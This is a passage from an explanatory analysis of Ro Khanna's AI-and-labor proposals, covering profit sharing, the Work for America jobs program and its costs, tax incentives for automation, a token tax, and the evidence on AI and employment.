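The evidence for profit sharing is better. France has long required larger companies to share part of their profits above a normal return with workers, and in the early 1990s it lowered the threshold from 100 employees to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023), by Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar, compares newly covered companies with others. The requirement raised labor's share of the companies' income by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the profit share by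 1.4 points. Lower-skilled workers gained, while higher-skilled workers' total pay stayed about the same. The economists found no effect on investment or productivity.

Before the reform, an unusual number of French companies stayed just below 100 employees, apparently to avoid the cost of the requirement. Khanna's rule for "large" companies would also need a threshold, and some American companies would probably stay under it. The French results still support his main point, since the money reached workers and the companies kept investing. They don't support the popular claim that profit sharing makes people work harder.

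The evidence for shorter weeks is promising but weaker. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, compared with employees at 12 organizations that kept their usual hours. But the employers had volunteered, and were presumably the ones most confident that a shorter week would work. A legal requirement would also cover hospitals and factories that need someone present at all hours.

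### Khanna's bills

Khanna appears not to have introduced a bill of his own that would require bargaining over AI, profit sharing or shorter working weeks. He has come closest by cosponsoring the Reward Work Act, which would put worker directors on company boards. His support for worker directors predates his campaign on AI, since LegiScan's *Reward Work Act* (2019) lists him among the sponsors of a version that died in committee. Representative Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois introduced the current version on April 30, 2026, with Khanna as an original cosponsor, according to U.S. Congress' *Reward Work Act* (2026). It would also stop listed companies from buying back their own shares on stock exchanges.

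Khanna's own recent proposals deal with other problems. The Human Control Over AI Act, which he announced in September, concerns safety rules and the licensing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In October he and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to ban non-compete agreements for employees earning under $100,000 (McGreevy, 2026, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*). Workers who can leave for a competitor have more bargaining power, but the ban would give them no formal say over AI.

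Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has moved further on AI and jobs with a bill that would tax the industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, quotes the Teamsters' Sean O'Brien praising the bill for "putting working people at the table".

Khanna told the Beacon that Republicans would not pass AI legislation and that Democrats first had to win back Congress. He may find it easier to work through labor law. In June 2026, 20 House Republicans helped pass the Faster Labor Contracts Act, 230 to 193, according to the Congressional Labor Caucus' *20 House Republicans Break Ranks to Join Democrats in Passing Pro-Union Bill* (2026). The act is meant to speed up first contracts at newly unionized workplaces. As introduced, it would send stalled talks to mediation and then to binding arbitration,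 which would also give Khanna's bargaining plan a way to end a deadlock.

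## Taxing AI and funding public jobs

Bargaining rights don't help graduates whom no company will hire. In September 2025, Khanna proposed a federal agency for them. Axios reported that his "future workforce administration" would hire from schools across the country and put young people to work for a few years "so their skills don't atrophy."

In 2018 Khanna was promoting a much larger program, a federal job guarantee. The Intercept (2018) quoted him warning that places suspicious of government jobs needed a choice between public and private work. Economists Jared Bernstein and Dean Baker (who later criticized Khanna's account of trade) praised the goal but feared that existing proposals could draw 20 to 30 million workers out of private jobs.

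By February 2026 the agency was the fourth of seven principles for AI, which Khanna presented at Stanford University, published through Fox News and repeated in his April manifesto:

1. Keep humans in the loop, starting with truck drivers.
2. Require every large company to bargain with its workers.
3. End the tax code's bias against hiring people, and pay every American a "data dividend".
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration.
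5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them.
6. Stop algorithms from spreading hate and violent content.
7. Regulate AI through a federal agency, with mandatory outside checks on advanced models.

### The size and cost of Work for America

In his National Press Club speech on April 14, Khanna renamed the program Work for America and modeled it on the Works Progress Administration (WPA) of the 1930s. He offered a place to "every young person, out of high school or college". In a May op-ed for The Wall Street Journal, he reduced this to one million jobs, and in June he told Krugman the program would cost about $50 billion a year. By August the figure was $60 billion. *Rep. Khanna's 14-Point Plan for America* (Khanna, 2026) set the pay at $60,000 and described the recruits as college or trade school graduates. It did not mention people straight out of high school.

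The April and May versions differ greatly in size. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year. If all of them took a three-year place at $60,000 a year, the government would pay 12 million people a total of $720 billion a year. A program with one million three-year places could admit about 333,000 people a year, or one in twelve of those turning 18. Many young people wouldn't apply, but a program of that size still couldn't promise everyone a job. Its size does largely resolve Bernstein and Baker's worry about drawing too many workers out of the private sector.

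The proposal is also small compared with the WPA, its model. The WPA employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, roughly 6% of the labor force. One million jobs would be about 0.6% of today's labor force.

The $60 billion covers only wages. The employer's payroll tax would add about $4.6 billion, and the program would also need health insurance, supervisors and materials. If these costs came to 30% of wages, the program would cost $78 billion a year.

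Khanna would raise the most money from a 5% annual tax on billionaires' wealth, which he has proposed with Bernie Sanders. In April he estimated the revenue at $4.7 trillion. In his November essay, *America's Next New Deal* (2026), he put it at more than $4 trillion "over a decade". That is about $400 billion a year, of which Work for America would use 15% to 20%.

The estimate that the tax would raise more than $4 trillion in ten years assumes that billionaires' fortunes keep growing despite the tax and that few billionaires avoid it. Khanna says those fortunes equal 22% of the economy, or about $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion in the first year. He has also promised the same money, together with defense cuts, to free college, free childcare and public schools. The jobs program costs little enough that the tax could fund it even if revenue fell far below the estimate, but it would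 have to compete with those plans.

The program's wage could also cause problems. Khanna's August plan sets a minimum salary of $60,000 for teachers, and he told Geanous that recruits could work as teacher's assistants. An assistant just out of college might earn as much as the teacher running the class. In low-wage towns, small businesses would struggle to match the program's pay. Tying pay to local wages would reduce both problems.

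### The tax code's bias toward machines

Khanna says the tax code gives employers a reason to choose software over people. In February he said companies pay "about zero tax" on digital tools and about 30% when they hire workers. In April he changed the first figure to "5 percent or less". He credits both versions to Daron Acemoglu.

The April version is closer to the research. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of that decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. A 2025 tax law made an immediate, full deduction permanent for most equipment.

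If Khanna's percentages were simply added to the price, an employer would pay $130,000 for a $100,000 worker. Software taxed at 5% would cost the same if its pre-tax price were about $123,800. A company could save money by replacing the worker even if the software cost almost 24% more than the worker before tax. Acemoglu calls automation that displaces workers but barely raises productivity "so-so automation".

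This example overstates the difference an employer faces directly. The 30% includes income tax, which comes out of the worker's pay. The employer's payroll tax is 7.65%, which brings the worker's cost to $107,650, so software is cheaper only if its price before tax is below about $102,500. Income tax can still raise the cost of hiring if workers demand higher salaries to make up for it. The example also misapplies the 5%. Acemoglu and his coauthors apply that rate to the owner's net return after depreciation, so the tax on software is well below 5% of its purchase price.

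Depreciation matters less for companies that rent AI. A company that pays for a model by the token deducts the bill right away, just as it deducts wages. Faster depreciation helps the data center's owner and benefits the customer only through lower prices. For the customer, the main difference is that employing workers also means paying payroll tax and health insurance, which is how Khanna explained the bias to Krugman in June.

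Free-market critics reject the idea of a bias. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson points out that employers already deduct wages in full, so an immediate deduction for machines only treats them the same way. He cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours, though it found some harm to low-skilled workers. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, called a similar MIT proposal to tax machinery part of a "neo-Luddite reaction" and said it would hold down wages. Watson is right about the deductions, but they don't cancel the payroll tax. His robot evidence also ends in 2007, long before generative AI.

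The remedy in the 2020 study is more careful than Khanna's slogan about taxing machines instead of workers. Acemoglu and colleagues would ideally cut the tax on labor to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%, which they estimate would increase employment by 4%. If Congress couldn't do that, they would add a tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people still do comparatively well. A machine that saved 5% on such a task would no longer be worth buying, but one that halved the cost would be. Alongside this tax, they would slightly lower taxes on capital in general.

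A billionaire tax would do little to correct the bias toward automation. *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), the Brookings Institution's summary of an earlier draft, reports the economists' view that higher corporate taxes and smaller depreciation deductions could curb excessive automation better than higher taxes on wealthy individuals. Cutting payroll tax would be more direct still, but Khanna does not propose this in his April manifesto or his November essay.

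### The token tax and the data dividend

A token tax taxes AI use by the token, the small unit of text or data that a model processes. In his manifesto, Khanna wanted it to apply to AI "used by businesses that displace labor". He told Krugman that it would be easy to implement because companies already pay for tokens, and that it would discourage automation and raise money.

Collecting the tax from a large AI company would be simple, but deciding which tokens displaced a worker would be much harder. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer patients' calls and lays off two receptionists, then uses the same model to draft notes so that its nurses have more time for patients. The AI company's bill looks the same for both uses. If the hospital had waited for the receptionists to retire, there wouldn't even be a layoff as evidence of displacement. Congress could avoid the problem by taxing every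 token, but that would also tax the nurses' use of the model, which is the kind of AI use Khanna wants more of.

A bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas mostly takes that second route. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs as joining him in introducing it on August 7; Khanna was not among them. The bill would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever produced more, and spend the proceeds on a Work Protection Administration. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company using the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, a condition that raises the problem of the receptionists again.

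The proposed tax rates are low. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they would start at 2% of token value or 3% of revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. At 3%, every $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000. Paying for all of Work for America at that rate would take $2 trillion in sales a year, far more than the industry earns now. Even at 10%, which DuckDuckGo's founder said his company would be willing to pay, it would take $600 billion.

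Khanna's suggestion that a token tax could fund the whole program is therefore unrealistic for now. Casar's sliding rate suits the uncertainty better, because the program would stay small unless unemployment rose. Casar accepts in an op-ed that the tax may slow AI adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", since workers would have longer to adapt. A 3% tax would probably not slow adoption much.

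Khanna's data dividend would send every American an annual check for the data they generate, but his manifesto doesn't give an amount or say who would pay. Paying people according to the value of their data would be difficult, because a model is trained on data from millions of people and would hardly change without any one person's. Equal checks would be simpler. Paying $100 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $34 billion, more than half the cost of Work for America. Khanna estimated that a plan of Sam Altman's would pay each American about $1,000 a year, and dismissed it as "not exactly universal income".

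### Factories and trade schools

Work for America is part of what Khanna calls economic patriotism, a program that also relies on industrial policy, government action to build up chosen industries or regions. His precedent is the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidizing American semiconductor factories, which he says he helped write. He wants a National Industrial Bank to similarly support production of steel, ships, drones and other goods in places that lost their industry, such as Lorain, Ohio, and Johnstown, Pennsylvania. His August plan sets a target of at least 100 new factories. In July he introduced the Industrial Bank for American Manufacturing Act with Debbie Dingell and Tom Suozzi, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

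New factories can matter a lot to a town without employing many people. A solar-equipment plant that Khanna visited in Leetsdale, Pennsylvania, has about 60 workers and a robotic arm that lifts and inspects steel tubes. A hundred plants like it would employ 6,000 people. Chip factories and shipyards are much larger, but even a hundred of them with 1,000 workers each would employ only 100,000 people, a tenth as many as Work for America.

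The case for his 1,000 new trade schools and tech institutes is stronger. He would spend $75 billion on them over ten years, or $75 million each. At a steel mill in Koppel, where robots now load the furnace, a senior director told Geanous that the company struggled to find electricians and mechanics. The schools would train people for jobs that employers already can't fill, and some of those jobs exist because of automation.

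### Evidence on AI and employment

National figures don't yet show mass job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. But the count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, and reduced hiring is how AI would be most likely to hurt new graduates.

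Youth unemployment was 7.6% in April, down from a peak of 9.2% the year before, according to Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*. This is compatible with the Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in AI-exposed jobs relative to other jobs, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. She has a job, but she has lost the start of her career, and her skills may fade in the way Khanna described in 2025. He was careful about the cause when he spoke to Krugman, calling AI "one of the variables" and noting that technology executives also blame overhiring during the pandemic.

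Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that AI produces large gains on individual tasks but smaller effects across whole companies. In one study he cites, an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14% more issues per hour, and novices about 34% more. This helps novices who have jobs, but an employer with a fixed number of issues to resolve could use about 75 novices instead of 100. Much of this research tested models from 2023 to 2025, and companies now have far more capable ones.

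The case for taxing capital doesn't depend on unemployment. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to government data reported by Common Dreams (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The decline began decades ago, so AI can't explain all of it, but the figure supports Khanna's complaint about who is collecting the gains.

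Angelo says Khanna's plan has a "blind spot" for the many graduates who have already trained for jobs that AI threatens. Asked about them, Khanna proposed making education cheaper, which would come too late to help them. He also predicted more legal work on AI governance, and more health care jobs under Medicare for All. Angelo cites an Economic Policy Institute estimate that a single-payer system would create demand for 2.3 million health workers while eliminating 1.8 million jobs in insurance and billing. Software engineers would still have to retrain for health care jobs such as nursing.

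Work for America could help these graduates if it gave them work in their own field, such as improving government websites. Most of the tasks Khanna lists, including opening parks, cleaning up toxic sites and providing childcare, are useful but wouldn't keep a programmer's skills fresh.

In November Khanna went beyond taxes and called for "banning AI from replacing workers", including those in hospitality and customer support. Rinehart's example shows how hard such a ban would be to enforce. If an AI assistant lets each support agent handle more calls, a company can shrink its staff over time without AI taking over any one person's job.

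### Khanna's bills and the race with China

Khanna has introduced bills for the billionaire tax and the industrial bank, but apparently none for the token tax or Work for America. His September AI safety bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, doesn't seem to include either one. It would temporarily ban AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026), but apparently has no job provisions.

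In early December 2026 he gave a new reason for wanting the United States to lead in AI. Speaking as the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, he said that only regulation and taxes could keep AI from wiping out jobs, and that "we can't do that if the best AI isn't American", according to Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. He also repeated his call for a global pause on AI that exceeds human capabilities. In June, when Krugman objected that an AI tax would help China, Khanna had instead argued that the United States should compete on safety and quality rather than join a race to the bottom.

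The December argument is right about some of his taxes. A tax on billionaires or company profits raises more money when the most successful AI companies and their owners are American. But a token tax could also raise money from the use of foreign models, because Congress could tax an American company for using one, much as it taxes imported goods. This is harder when a company downloads a Chinese model for free and runs it on its own computers, because there is no sale to tax. Congress would have to tax the company running the model, as Casar's bill does in some cases. If it taxed only the American companies that sell AI, their customers would have a reason to switch to the Chinese models that Khanna is worried about.
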